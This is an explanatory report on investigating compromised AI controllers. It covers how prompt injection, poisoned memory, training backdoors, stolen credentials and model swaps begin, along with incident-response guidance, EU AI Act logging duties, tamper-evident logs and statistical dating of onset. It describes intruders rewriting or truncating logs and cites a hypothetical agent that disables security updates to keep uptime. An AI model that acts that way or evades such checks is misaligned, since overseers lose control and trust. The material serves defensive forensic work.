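# Investigating a compromised AI controller: dating the compromise, reviewing later outputs and deciding what to reverse

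## What an AI controller is, how it is compromised, and what investigators must find out

An AI controller is an AI system whose outputs take effect in the world, with or without a human approving each one. It may pay an invoice, refuse a benefit or open a valve. If its operator suspects that somebody has tampered with it, or that it has stopped following its instructions, switching it off prevents new decisions but leaves earlier ones in force. Investigators then have to estimate when the problem began, review the system's outputs since then, and decide what to reverse.

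AI controllers differ in what they control. An agent that pays invoices reads suppliers' bills, matches them against orders and sends bank transfers. A system that rules on benefit claims compares each application with official records and grants or refuses the money. A system that sets plant controls, for instance at a waterworks, reads sensors and adjusts pumps and chemical dosing every few minutes. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments", and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition. All three examples meet it. The term "controller" is narrower and covers only AI systems whose outputs are carried out.

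Many newer controllers are agents, which are systems built on a large language model that work towards a goal through many steps and call software tools as they go. An agent's trace is the recorded sequence of its inputs, messages, tool calls and results. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a range of autonomy, from an agent that waits for a human to press "approve" to one that acts continuously on its own. They also separate the autonomy that designers intended from the autonomy the agent had when the incident happened. Investigators need to know both, because a clerk who is meant to check payments but approves hundreds a day without opening them is, in effect, not checking them.

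### Where a compromise can sit, and when it begins

An AI controller is compromised when something other than its legitimate operators and instructions shapes its outputs. The source may be an intruder, tampered data, or the model's own departure from what its operators told it to do. The onset is the earliest moment at which the compromise could have affected an output, which may be long before the first output that actually went wrong. The timing of the onset depends on which part of the system is compromised.

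An injected instruction is the simplest case. The agent reads an email, web page or invoice as part of its work, and the model follows a command in the text. The compromise begins when the agent reads the command, which may be days after the document arrived. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that the effect normally ends with the current context (the text the model has in front of it during a task) unless the agent copies the instruction into something that lasts.

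Memory is one such lasting thing. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and when a false note gets in, the onset is the write, although the effect appears only when the agent later retrieves the note. *MemoryDojo* (2026) sets out the timing formally for agents that update their memory at the end of each session and consult it at the start of the next. If an attacker plants text in session 12, the false note enters memory when session 12 closes, and session 13 is the first that can retrieve it. The attacker never has to come back. (If the planted text also steered session 12 directly, the onset moves back to the moment of reading.)

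A poisoned memory also may not affect every output. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested the writing, retrieval and use of poisoned memories as separate stages. When the agent had retrieved the poisoned memory, it took the action the attacker intended in 60 to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. A run of clean outputs after a suspected write is therefore weak evidence that the write was harmless.

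A poisoned document store works in much the same way, and it can also lead to poisoned memory. In the attack that *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) examines, an agent retrieves a malicious instruction from its organisation's own trusted documents, saves it to memory, and carries it out in a later session that has no access to the original conversation. The attack involves two writes, first to the document store and then to memory. If the agent was already consulting the store at the time of the first write, that write is the onset, because any later session that drew on the document could have gone wrong. An investigator who finds the memory entry and looks no further will then date the onset too late.

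When a compromise comes from changed configuration or tools, its onset is the moment the change took effect. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2025, a change to its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Such a change can be easy to date if the operator keeps a change log. Changes to tools run by an outside vendor are harder to date, since the vendor may alter them without the change appearing in the operator's records.

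If an agent's credentials are stolen, the compromise begins when the thief can first use them. The thief may then act without involving the model at all. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that someone with an agent's keys can invoke sensitive operations under its identity and bypass its guardrails. A payment made this way would appear in the bank's records as the agent's, but the agent's own trace would contain no matching entry.

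When a controller's model is replaced, the compromise begins at the swap. *FALC* (2026) lists the replacement of a deployed model with a malicious one among the crimes that AI forensics must cover. In such a case, the investigator's first task is probably to establish whether a swap took place. A new model can also cause trouble without anyone intending harm, and investigators can sometimes date such a fault without being able to explain it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it overly flattering, and Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI.

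A backdoor from training is a hidden behaviour in the model's weights (the numbers set during training) that stays inactive until a trigger appears. It is planted before deployment, so every output of that model is suspect, including those from months when the model seemed to work well. Matsuoka treats planting and triggering as separate events, and different people may be responsible for them. The date of the trigger therefore does not show when the backdoor was planted.

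Finally, a controller may depart from its instructions without any intruder. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates to avoid reboots. Because there was no break-in, investigators must date the onset of the behaviour itself. If the tendency was in the model from the start, the onset is deployment. If a new instruction, a new tool or an unfamiliar kind of case brought it out, the onset is when that was introduced, and investigators may struggle to tell which of several changes was responsible.

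These causes can look alike from outside. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case in which a financial firm's assistant begins, over several weeks, to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. At first, a poisoned training set, a corrupted document, an injected instruction and a model update are all plausible causes. The model's provider, which holds the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm can show only that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and an outside regulator cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its inputs. If the firm had blamed the document, it would have wrongly dated the compromise to the day the document entered the store and failed to review what the model did before then.

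Dehghantanha and Homayoun also insist that investigators consider the possibility that there was no attack and a model working as designed produced the harmful output. For example, a single wrong payment may just be a mistake.

### One timeline

Suppose a company's agent makes 500 supplier payments a day. On day 0 the company fully checks the agent and finds it sound. On day 60, after a supplier complains about a payment made on day 52, the company stops the agent. All 30,000 payment decisions the agent has made since the check are suspect.

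| Point on the timeline | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Last known good point | The latest moment at which independent evidence shows the controller was sound | Day 0 |
| Entry | An intruder, or tampered material, first gets into the system | Unknown; there may have been none |
| Onset | The compromise could first have affected an output | Unknown |
| First known bad output | The earliest output that investigators have shown the compromise altered | The payment of day 52, if they confirm it |
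| Detection | Somebody recognises that something is wrong | Day 60 |
| Containment | The compromise can no longer produce effects | Day 60, if stopping the agent was enough |

The suspect window runs from the last known good point until the operator stops the controller, and investigators narrow it as evidence allows. In the example, it is initially the whole sixty days. Starting it at day 52, the date of the earliest bad payment anyone has noticed, would be a mistake. Other suppliers may not have checked their accounts, and if the compromise redirected only a few payments, the earlier ones may have drawn no complaints.

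Onset can come long after entry, because an intruder may spend weeks in the company's network before touching the agent. Security firms measure dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and detection, and ordinary intrusions give some idea of its length. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of the security firm Mandiant, gives a median of 14 days for the firm's investigations in 2025 and 122 days for espionage cases. Organisations first found the evidence themselves in 52% of the investigations, so it is quite common to learn of an intrusion from someone else, as the company in the example does. None of these figures measures compromised AI controllers, and dwell time does not apply to a controller that went wrong without an intruder.

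The last known good point may also be wrong. A controller that already carries a dormant backdoor or a poisoned memory can pass a behavioural test if nothing in the test triggers it. Matsuoka adds that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave once it has tools, memory and permissions. The example assumes that the check on day 0 was good enough to rule out these problems. Real operators will often have a weaker check, and must then either look for an earlier good point or accept some risk that the window is too short.

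Containment can also come later than it seems. Stopping the agent does not disable a stolen key, which keeps working until somebody revokes it. Replacing the model does not remove a false entry from a shared memory, and the entry can still mislead other agents that read it.

### Since when, which outputs, and which to reverse

Investigators have to answer three questions. When was the controller first compromised? Which of its later outputs did the compromise affect? Which of those should the operator reverse?

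The date of the compromise determines which decisions investigators review. If they set it too late, they miss bad decisions made before that date, and if they set it too early, they spend time on sound ones and may unsettle people who relied on them. In the benefits office, setting the date a month too early could mean sending letters to thousands of claimants whose cases were handled properly.

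Many outputs within the window may be sound. Sorting them requires provenance, the record of which inputs and earlier actions each output depended on. If the cause was a single poisoned document and the records show which payments drew on it, the company can exclude most of the 30,000 from review. Without such records, it faces a look-back review, a re-examination of past decisions after their source has proved unreliable. In either case, investigators must search beyond the controller, because a false payment may already have changed a cash forecast or a supplier's credit limit. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) advise responders in *When the Playbook Breaks* to ask what was reachable from the compromised session, including which other systems trusted its outputs.

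Finding that an output was wrong does not settle whether to reverse it. Some decisions can be cancelled, such as the grant of an access right. Others need a compensating action, which is a new action, such as a refund, that offsets an earlier one that cannot be erased. The benefits office can pay a refused claimant what it owes, but the claimant has gone without the money in the meantime. No command to the plant can remove a chemical from water that people have already drunk. Reversal can also do harm, for example when a company claws back a correct payment from an honest supplier.

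### Why ordinary forensics does not carry over unchanged

Investigators use many of the methods of digital forensics, the practice of preserving and examining evidence from computers. They copy the evidence, record who handled the copies and build a timeline. But some assumptions of digital forensics do not hold for AI controllers.

An AI controller may respond differently when given the same input again. Meghnagi and colleagues observe that the same malicious prompt can succeed in one session and fail in the next. Investigators therefore rely mainly on replaying the records of what happened, and much less on running the system again. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list what a faithful re-run may depend on: the model version, the settings, the random seed, the state of the document store and of the tools, and any update the provider has made since. If the company feeds the invoice of day 52 to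 its agent again and gets a correct payment, that doesn't show the agent was working properly on day 52. The poisoned memory may no longer be there, or the model may have produced a different output this time.

A compromised controller uses its own valid credentials throughout, so it does not show another familiar sign of intrusion, an account in use where it should not be. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario close to the running example, in which an organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and gives it broad access to financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, then changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did carry out the actions, which delays detection.

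A compromised controller's outputs may look normal. Meghnagi and colleagues note that when an attacker's messages get a customer chatbot to reveal another person's data, the exchange looks like any other successful request in network traffic. A diverted payment can also be for an ordinary amount, at an ordinary hour, with an invoice attached. A search for anomalies will miss it, so investigators have to compare the payment with facts from outside the controller, such as bank details that the supplier itself confirms.

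The records may be damaged or gone. A compromised agent with write access to its own logs can alter them, which is why there is interest in tamper-evident logs, where such changes can be detected. Organisations may also have deleted old, unaltered logs before an investigation begins. Kutscher reports intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days in organisations that commonly keep logs for 90 days.

Investigators still borrow most of their methods for AI controllers from other fields. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) present what they call the first empirical forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They write that little is known about how investigators can reconstruct such a system's internal state and actions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun offer a workflow that runs from collecting evidence to reporting on it, but say that nobody has yet evaluated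 it across a body of real cases.

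## What practice guides and law require, and how logs are protected

An operator that suspects its AI controller has been compromised will probably begin with a guide to ordinary incident response, which means containing and repairing a security breach. The best-known American guide comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, which replaced its 2012 edition in April 2025. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* that methods now change too often for one fixed document to list them, so they set out what responders should achieve at each stage and leave most of the technique to other publications. One of these, NIST's 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, covers the handling of digital evidence.

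The guide closest to the subject is CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an open project in which AI and security companies write shared guidance. The framework follows NIST's sequence of incident response steps and adds advice for language models, agents and the document stores they search.

The guides differ on what counts as an incident, and this can decide whether anyone investigates. Nelson and colleagues use the definition in US law, under which an incident is an event that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that breaks a law or a security policy. An agent that switches off security updates to avoid reboots would meet this definition, but a benefits system that starts refusing valid claims without any intruder involved might not. CoSAI's list of incident types includes agents that take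 unexpected actions, so an operator that follows it would at least open a file on the benefits system.

### Preserving the evidence

CoSAI tells responders to make forensic copies before they contain the incident. The copies should include the model's weights and the state of the vector database, which an agent uses to look up documents by meaning. The order matters because several of the containment measures CoSAI lists destroy evidence. For a system with memory, these measures include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. If the company in the running example took those steps first, it would delete the false note and the record of when the agent wrote it, which may be the date of onset.

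Copying takes time, though, and the agent may still be paying the wrong people. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body that gives guidance on incidents involving language models, puts stopping ongoing harm first and advises responders to choose containment they can reverse. An operator can follow both pieces of advice by disabling the payment tool, which stops the transfers and leaves the memory unchanged. The operator can then copy the memory before clearing it.

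The company also needs the exact text the model produced because, as CoSAI points out, running the model again may not reproduce it. Nelson and colleagues say responders should weigh the cost of keeping the hardware and software they will need to read the evidence in future. A company that rents its model from a vendor can't copy the weights, but it can record which version it used and ask the vendor not to retire it.

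NIST asks organisations to document who handled the evidence, and suggests bringing in outside investigators if a member of the response team may be involved in the incident. Using AI tools in the response raises a similar concern. CoSAI encourages responders to use AI to summarise evidence, but warns that attackers can target such tools and mentions isolated environments as a precaution. For example, the log of a prompt injection contains the injected prompt, which could also affect a language model that reads the log to summarise it.

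Careful handling can't make up for records the operator never kept. In 2006, NIST advised organizations to send audit records to secure central servers, keep old backups for a set period, and maintain file hashes (short digital fingerprints) and records of system configurations. This advice still fits, because these measures can help establish a last known good point. If the hash of the agent's instruction file on day 40 matches the hash from day 0, the agent had the same instructions on both days, although somebody could have changed the file in between and then restored it.

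For AI systems, CoSAI recommends logging the time, the identity that acted, the full prompt and output, the model's name and version, the documents the agent retrieved, the tools it called, and a session number that links records across systems. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also recommends recording whether a human approved each tool call, where the output went, and every change to plugins, permissions or guardrails. An investigator of a prompt injection can use these records to trace, for example, an invoice into the agent's context and then to a tool call and a payment.

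To trace poisoned memory, investigators need a record of when the memory was written. CoSAI's list of log fields has no entry for memory writes, though some would appear as tool calls. When it announced the framework, however, CoSAI (2025) listed changes of memory state among the things to capture. If the log records only what the agent retrieved, it may show that a false note was in use by session 13 but not which session created it.

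Prompts often contain personal data. For operators that can't store them in full, the Isle of Man centre suggests keeping a redacted version, or a hash together with the time, the user and the model. With a hash, investigators can confirm that the agent received a suspicious prompt if somebody still has a copy of it, but they can't recover the text of an unknown prompt.

### Building the timeline and setting the scope

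Nelson and colleagues ask responders to work out the sequence of events and which systems each event involved, and to look for the root causes. They say that estimating the size of an incident is often one of the most challenging parts of the work. Responders should search for signs of compromise in other potential targets as well as in the systems they know the attacker targeted. If they skip this search or do it superficially, the incident may continue elsewhere unnoticed. In the example, any other agent that reads the same memory is a potential target.

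The Isle of Man centre's scoping questions suit AI controllers better. Responders ask which sessions were involved, which prompts and documents the agent read, which tools it called, what those calls did, and whether anybody had changed plugins or permissions. An investigator who can answer these questions for one bad payment knows what to search for when reviewing other payments.

This advice gives no method for dating the onset, and some published advice could lead responders to make the suspect window too short. CoSAI recommends that the review after an incident document the timeline "from detection through resolution". That timeline helps to judge how quickly the team reacted, but in the example it would begin on day 60, after the damage. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* puts a successful prompt injection in its second-highest incident class, for which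 it prescribes reviewing the last 24 hours of audit logs to assess the scope. For the paying agent, that review would cover about 500 of the 30,000 suspect decisions and miss the payment on day 52.

### Repairing the system, and the decisions it has already made

In CoSAI's guidance, the repair depends on which part of the system was damaged. Responders remove poisoned documents and rebuild the numerical index made from them, restore a tampered model to an earlier secure version, and correct the prompts. They then test the repair, partly by trying to reproduce the attack. Such attacks do not succeed every time, so testers would have to repeat them.

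Nelson and colleagues recommend restoring systems from clean backups, after checking them for signs of compromise. That check is harder for an agent's memory, because a false note is ordinary text, with no malware for a scanner to find. A copy of the memory from day 30 may already contain the note. The safe choice is a backup from before the compromise began, so the company needs to estimate that date first.

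All this repairs the controller but leaves the 30,000 payments as they are. Nelson and colleagues define eradication as mitigating an incident's effects, which could include correcting a wrong payment, but their examples are deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing vulnerabilities. Their recovery stage restores systems and services. Their recommendations for responding and recovering don't include re-examining what a system decided while it was compromised. They do advise organisations to notify affected third parties where law or contract requires it, which may prompt a supplier to check its account.

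CoSAI's general response workflow also does not describe how to review or reverse decisions that a compromised system has already made. Its remedy for bad outputs is filtering and content moderation, which affect only later outputs. It suggests that investigators ask whether any other manipulation of data or systems took place, and it includes a step for documenting the impact on the business.

The Isle of Man centre comes closest, advising operators to restore from a known good state if the incident damaged the integrity of their data. This works for a file that the agent corrupted. But if the company restored its payment ledger to day 0, it would delete the record of every sound payment since then, and the diverted money would still be in the thief's account.

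This gap is understandable because the harm in an ordinary intrusion is often stolen data or a stopped service, and investigators don't expect to have to reopen decisions made by the compromised system. An operator of an AI controller can use these guides to secure the evidence and repair the system, but has to look elsewhere for help with past decisions.

### Logging and reporting under the EU AI Act

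The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some of this record-keeping. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The duties in the table cover only high-risk systems, which are those with a use listed in Annex III and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

| Article | Duty in the text adopted in 2024 | Applies from |
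|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26 | The deployer keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, monitors the system and tells the provider about serious incidents | Same dates |
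| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them | 2 August 2026, but see below |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", set the later dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the sections that contain Articles 12, 19 and 26 by amending *Article 113*, which sets the AI Act's timetable. The original date for the uses in Annex III was 2 August 2026. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these uses.

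Decisions on eligibility for public benefits also fall under Annex III, so the benefits office will have to keep logs starting in December 2027. Annex III does not cover paying suppliers' invoices, so the company in the running example probably has no logging duty under these articles.

The rules for a plant controller may depend on how it is built. One that acts as a safety component of the water supply falls under critical infrastructure. For AI in machinery, the omnibus moves the rules to the EU's machinery regulation, and the Commission must write the requirements of Article 12 and the duties of Articles 19 and 73 into that regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Article 26, which requires deployers to keep logs, is not among the provisions to be carried over, so that duty may no longer apply to AI in machinery.

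Article 73 is outside the postponed sections, so it applies from the act's general starting date, which *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives as 2 August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and most of the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in a postponed section. A provider could therefore argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027.

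The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A dosing error that made people ill would qualify. Unlawful refusals of benefits might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights.

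The 2024 text shortens the reporting limit to ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. (Microsoft's workflow also gives the 15-day limit, but cites Article 62, the provision's number in an early draft.) Nelson and colleagues write that recovery from an incident often takes weeks or months, so a provider may well have to report before it knows when the problem began. Article 73 accepts an incomplete first report. It also requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that wiped an agent's memory to see whether the fault went away, without informing them first, could break this rule.

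These articles do not provide for undoing decisions that a system has already made, such as refusing a benefit claim. The act defines "recall" as returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it, and "withdrawal" as keeping it off the market.

### How long logs last, and how long intruders go unnoticed

An operator can use logs to date the onset of a compromise only if it keeps them for longer than the time between the onset and the day someone stops routine deletion. Suppose a company keeps logs for 90 days and its agent is compromised on day 0. When the company stops the agent on day 60, it still has all the logs since the onset. If automatic deletion then continues until day 100 while the company investigates, the logs from the first ten days are lost. Microsoft's workflow forbids teams to rotate or delete audit logs for its most serious class of incident, and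 the same rule makes sense for any suspected compromise of a controller.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the rise in median dwell time, from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at the companies they target. The median was 122 days for both.

Logs kept for the usual 90 days would reach back to the start of more than half of Mandiant's cases overall, but fewer than half of its espionage cases. Logs kept for the AI Act's six months would reach the start of more than half of the espionage cases too. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers place on network devices, lasted nearly 400 days on average, so an organisation would need about thirteen months of logs to see the start of an average one.

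Mandiant warns that an organisation unable to establish the extent of an intrusion may have to assume the worst case and disclose it. For an AI controller, the worst case is that every decision since the last known good point is suspect.

These statistics come from intrusions that Mandiant's consultants investigated in 2025, and companies generally hire them after finding a problem they think is serious. The sample leaves out undiscovered intrusions, some of which may be very long, and small ones that companies dealt with themselves. It is hard to know whether these omissions raise or lower the median.

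In 14% of all the investigations, and 44% of the ransomware cases, victims found out because the attackers told them, as attackers must if they want a ransom. Somebody who redirects supplier payments has good reason to stay hidden, so the overall median may be too optimistic for that kind of compromise.

Since dwell time runs from the intruder's entry, it is only an upper limit on how long he had been affecting the controller.

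Kutscher advises organisations to keep logs well beyond 90 days. Storage costs and the personal data in prompts are among the reasons to keep them for less time, and NIST wants retention policies to provide for destroying data that an organisation no longer needs. CoSAI suggests settling these questions when designing the system. Organisations could balance these concerns by deleting full prompts earlier and keeping smaller records for longer, especially tool calls, memory writes and configuration changes. Investigators could still date a change, but they would know less about what caused it.

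### Making logs tamper-evident

Some of the intruders in Mandiant's cases cleared system logs or disguised their changes to files. Mandiant recommends forwarding logs to a central location immediately, which protects the entries already sent, and setting an alert for any log that stops unexpectedly. NIST goes further and asks organisations to be ready to show that nobody has altered their logs, which they can do with a tamper-evident log.

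The simplest kind is a hash chain. A hash function, written H, turns a text of any length into a short string called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and in practice nobody can find a second text that gives it too. Call the log entries e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. The logging program starts from a fixed value d₀ and calculates a digest for each entry from the entry itself and the digest before it:

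dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If someone changes the bank account number in entry 15,000, the digest of that entry no longer matches, and neither does any digest after it. An investigator who has a trustworthy copy of the latest digest can recalculate the chain from the start and see that the log has been changed.

Because H is public, an intruder who controls the machine can change entry 15,000 and recalculate every later digest, and the chain will look sound. The operator can limit this by regularly sending the latest digest to another organisation, perhaps every midnight. The intruder can't change the outside copy, so only entries made since the last midnight can be rewritten without being detected.

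Another remedy is to add a secret key to the calculation, so that an outsider can't produce valid digests. But the machine needs the key in order to write its log, and an intruder who takes over the machine takes the key as well. In the late 1990s, the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a way round this, in which the machine changes its key after every entry and destroys the old one. Leaving out some details, it works as follows:

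1. Before logging begins, the controller's machine and a separate, trusted machine agree on a secret first key, A₁.
2. To write entry i, the controller's machine calculates the digest dᵢ as in an ordinary hash chain. It then uses the current key Aᵢ to calculate a tag for that digest. Only somebody who has Aᵢ can produce the right tag.
3. It derives the next key from the current one: Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ).
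4. It erases Aᵢ.

Suppose an intruder takes over the paying agent's machine at the end of day 40, when the log has 20,000 entries. He finds the key A₂₀₀₀₁. He can calculate all later keys from it but no earlier ones, because nobody can work out a hash function's input from its output. To change entry 15,000 unnoticed, he would need A₁₅₀₀₀, which no longer exists on the machine. Investigators can take A₁ from the trusted machine, derive every key in turn and check every tag. If the intruder has altered entry 15,000, its tag will be wrong. The full scheme also encrypts each entry with a key derived in the same way, so he can't read the old entries either.

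This protection depends on erasing old keys. A full backup of the machine from day 20 may contain that day's key, and an intruder who finds the key can forge all log entries from then on. An operator that follows NIST's advice to keep regular backups should therefore leave the logging key out of them.

The intruder can also cut off the end of the log. If he deletes the last 1,000 entries, the remaining 19,000 will still pass the check. He can't add valid entries after the cut because the key for entry 19,001 is gone, but he can leave the log short and hope that investigators blame a crash. To detect the missing entries, the trusted machine needs a record of how many to expect, such as a count that the controller's machine sends regularly.

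If a log passes these checks, the entries written before the intruder obtained the keys have not changed since the machine wrote them. From entry 20,001 onwards, the intruder holds the current key and can write anything with a valid tag. The tags look the same before and after the takeover, so investigators need other evidence to date it. Once they have the date, they can rely on the entries before it.

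The check also can't show that an entry was true when the machine wrote it. If the agent's memory contains a false note that a supplier has changed banks, the agent may log the payment with the reason "supplier's new account", and the hash chain will preserve that false reason. Prompt injection and poisoned memory often work without anyone taking over the machine. In such cases the log may well be intact, but the investigator still has to work out which of its statements to believe.

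Even an intact log may be incomplete. Payments made with a stolen key, for example, never appear in the agent's log. To find them, the company must compare that log with records that other systems keep. CoSAI recommends preserving the logs of the components an AI system works with, such as web servers and databases. For an agent that makes payments, the most useful outside record is the bank's list of transfers.

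## Calculating the onset, the size of the review and the threshold for reversal

Once investigators have secured the logs and the bank's list of transfers, they can estimate when the paying agent was compromised, how many of its payments to check, and how sure they must be before reversing one. The methods come from quality control, auditing and medicine, and there is little evidence of how well they work on compromised AI controllers. All the company's figures in the running example are illustrative.

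### Bounds on the onset

The company found the agent sound on day 0, so the compromise began after that. If investigators confirm that the compromise altered the day 52 payment, it began no later than that payment, which leaves 52 possible days. The review has to continue to day 60 because the agent kept paying suppliers until then.

Medical laboratories regularly measure control samples with known values, and when a control fails, they face the similar problem of deciding which patients' results to distrust. The US regulation, in the text published by FindLaw, requires them to evaluate all results from the failed run "and since the last acceptable test run". *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* describes the same duty under ISO 15189, the international standard for these laboratories. A laboratory therefore can't start its review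 from the first result that a doctor found odd, and the company can't start from day 52 for the same reason.

The early bound depends on the quality of the last check. *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* describes a laboratory whose routine controls found no significant shift in its measurements of an antibiotic before the test's reagent was recalled in May 2016. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the agent was already compromised before day 0, and that the check catches 80% of compromises. The chance that it was compromised and passed is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, and the chance that it was sound is 90%, so the probability of an existing compromise after a pass is 2/92, or about 2%. If the check catches only 20%, the probability is about 8%, only slightly below the original 10%.

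The late bound assumes that the payment on day 52 resulted from the compromise. If the payment was an ordinary mistake, the onset could be as late as day 60, or there may have been no compromise at all.

Finding a cause with a known date can narrow the window much further. If the logs show that the agent wrote a false note to memory on day 31, and investigators can rule out other causes, the onset is day 31. Statistics are most useful when investigators have no such date or want to test the one they have.

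### Dating a change in the agent's behaviour

If investigators cannot date the cause, they can look for the day the agent started to behave differently. Statisticians call this change-point detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods for raising an alarm soon after a change, while the data are still coming in. Investigators already have all the data, but they can use the same statistics to estimate when a past change happened.

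They first need something to count. A thief who diverts a payment usually has to send it to a new account, so the company counts each day's payments to newly changed accounts. Suppose such payments average 5 a day when the agent is sound, and the compromise raises this to 10. For each day's count x, investigators compare how probable that count is at the two rates. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the log-likelihood ratio, written ℓ(x). If the payments occur independently and at a steady rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the formula is simple:

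ℓ(x) = x ln(10/5) − (10 − 5) = 0.693x − 5

A positive value favours the higher rate. A day with 12 such payments gives 3.3, and a day with 4 gives −2.2. The values are in nats, and each extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Once the rate has doubled, the average day adds 0.693 × 10 − 5, or about 1.9 nats, of evidence for the change. A day at the normal rate subtracts about 1.5 nats on average. The CUSUM statistic (short for "cumulative sum") uses this difference. It is a running total that never falls below zero:

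Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓ(xₜ)), starting from W₀ = 0

While the agent is sound, the total keeps returning to zero. After the onset it climbs, and the operator raises an alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Results from Xie and colleagues imply that a threshold of ln 365, or 5.9, keeps false alarms to about one a year. They also imply that the average delay is roughly the threshold divided by the daily evidence, which is about three days for the doubled rate. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM alarms to catch failures in language-model agents as they happen.

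CUSUM was built to raise alarms. To date the onset, investigators need a probability for each possible day, which they can get from Bayes' rule:

P(onset on day k, given the counts) ∝ πₖ × exp(ℓ(xₖ) + ℓ(xₖ₊₁) + … + ℓ(x₆₀))

Here πₖ is the prior, the probability investigators assign to day k before looking at the counts. The sign ∝ means they then scale the results to add up to 1. The simplest prior gives days 1 to 52 equal weight and all other days none, which builds in the hard bounds. Investigators could instead base the prior on dwell times such as Mandiant's, though these are measured from the intruder's entry, which may come long before the onset.

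Suppose the daily counts stay near 5 until the late thirties and near 10 from the early forties. The table shows the days in between.

| Day | Payments to newly changed accounts | ℓ(x), in nats | CUSUM | Probability that the onset was this day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5 | −1.53 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 37 | 4 | −2.23 | 0 | 1.4% |
| 38 | 6 | −0.84 | 0 | 12.7% |
| 39 | 7 | −0.15 | 0 | 29.5% |
| 40 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 34.3% |
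| 41 | 11 | 2.62 | 3.17 | 19.9% |
| 42 | 9 | 1.24 | 4.41 | 1.4% |
| 43 | 10 | 1.93 | 6.34 | 0.4% |
| 44 | 12 | 3.32 | 9.66 | 0.1% |

If the company had been running CUSUM with a threshold of 5.9, the alarm would have gone off on day 43, more than two weeks before the company stopped the agent. In hindsight, day 40 is the most probable onset, and there is a 96% probability that the onset fell between days 38 and 41. The high counts after day 44 make it more certain that a change happened, but they hardly help to date it, because they add the same amount to the sum for every earlier candidate onset day.

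This calculation assumes that a change took place, but investigators can also give "no change" its own prior. *A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (2026) does this for changes in how fast individual respondents answer, and reports the most probable change-point, a set of credible dates and the probability of no change.

### Why the review should start before the most probable day

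The probabilities for the days before day 40 add up to 44%, so a review that starts on day 40 has a 44% chance of missing some of the affected payments. Starting on day 38 reduces that chance to less than 2% and adds only 1,000 payments to the review.

How early to start depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let a be the cost of reviewing one day's payments for nothing, and b the net loss from skipping a day on which the agent was already compromised. Adding day k to the review is worthwhile if

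P(onset on or before day k) × b > P(onset after day k) × a

The review should therefore start on the first day when the probability that the onset has already happened exceeds a/(a + b). If missing an affected day is 19 times as bad as reviewing a sound one, this fraction is 5%. In the table, that probability is under 2% on day 37 and about 14% on day 38, so the review starts on day 38. An operator more worried about missing affected payments would start earlier.

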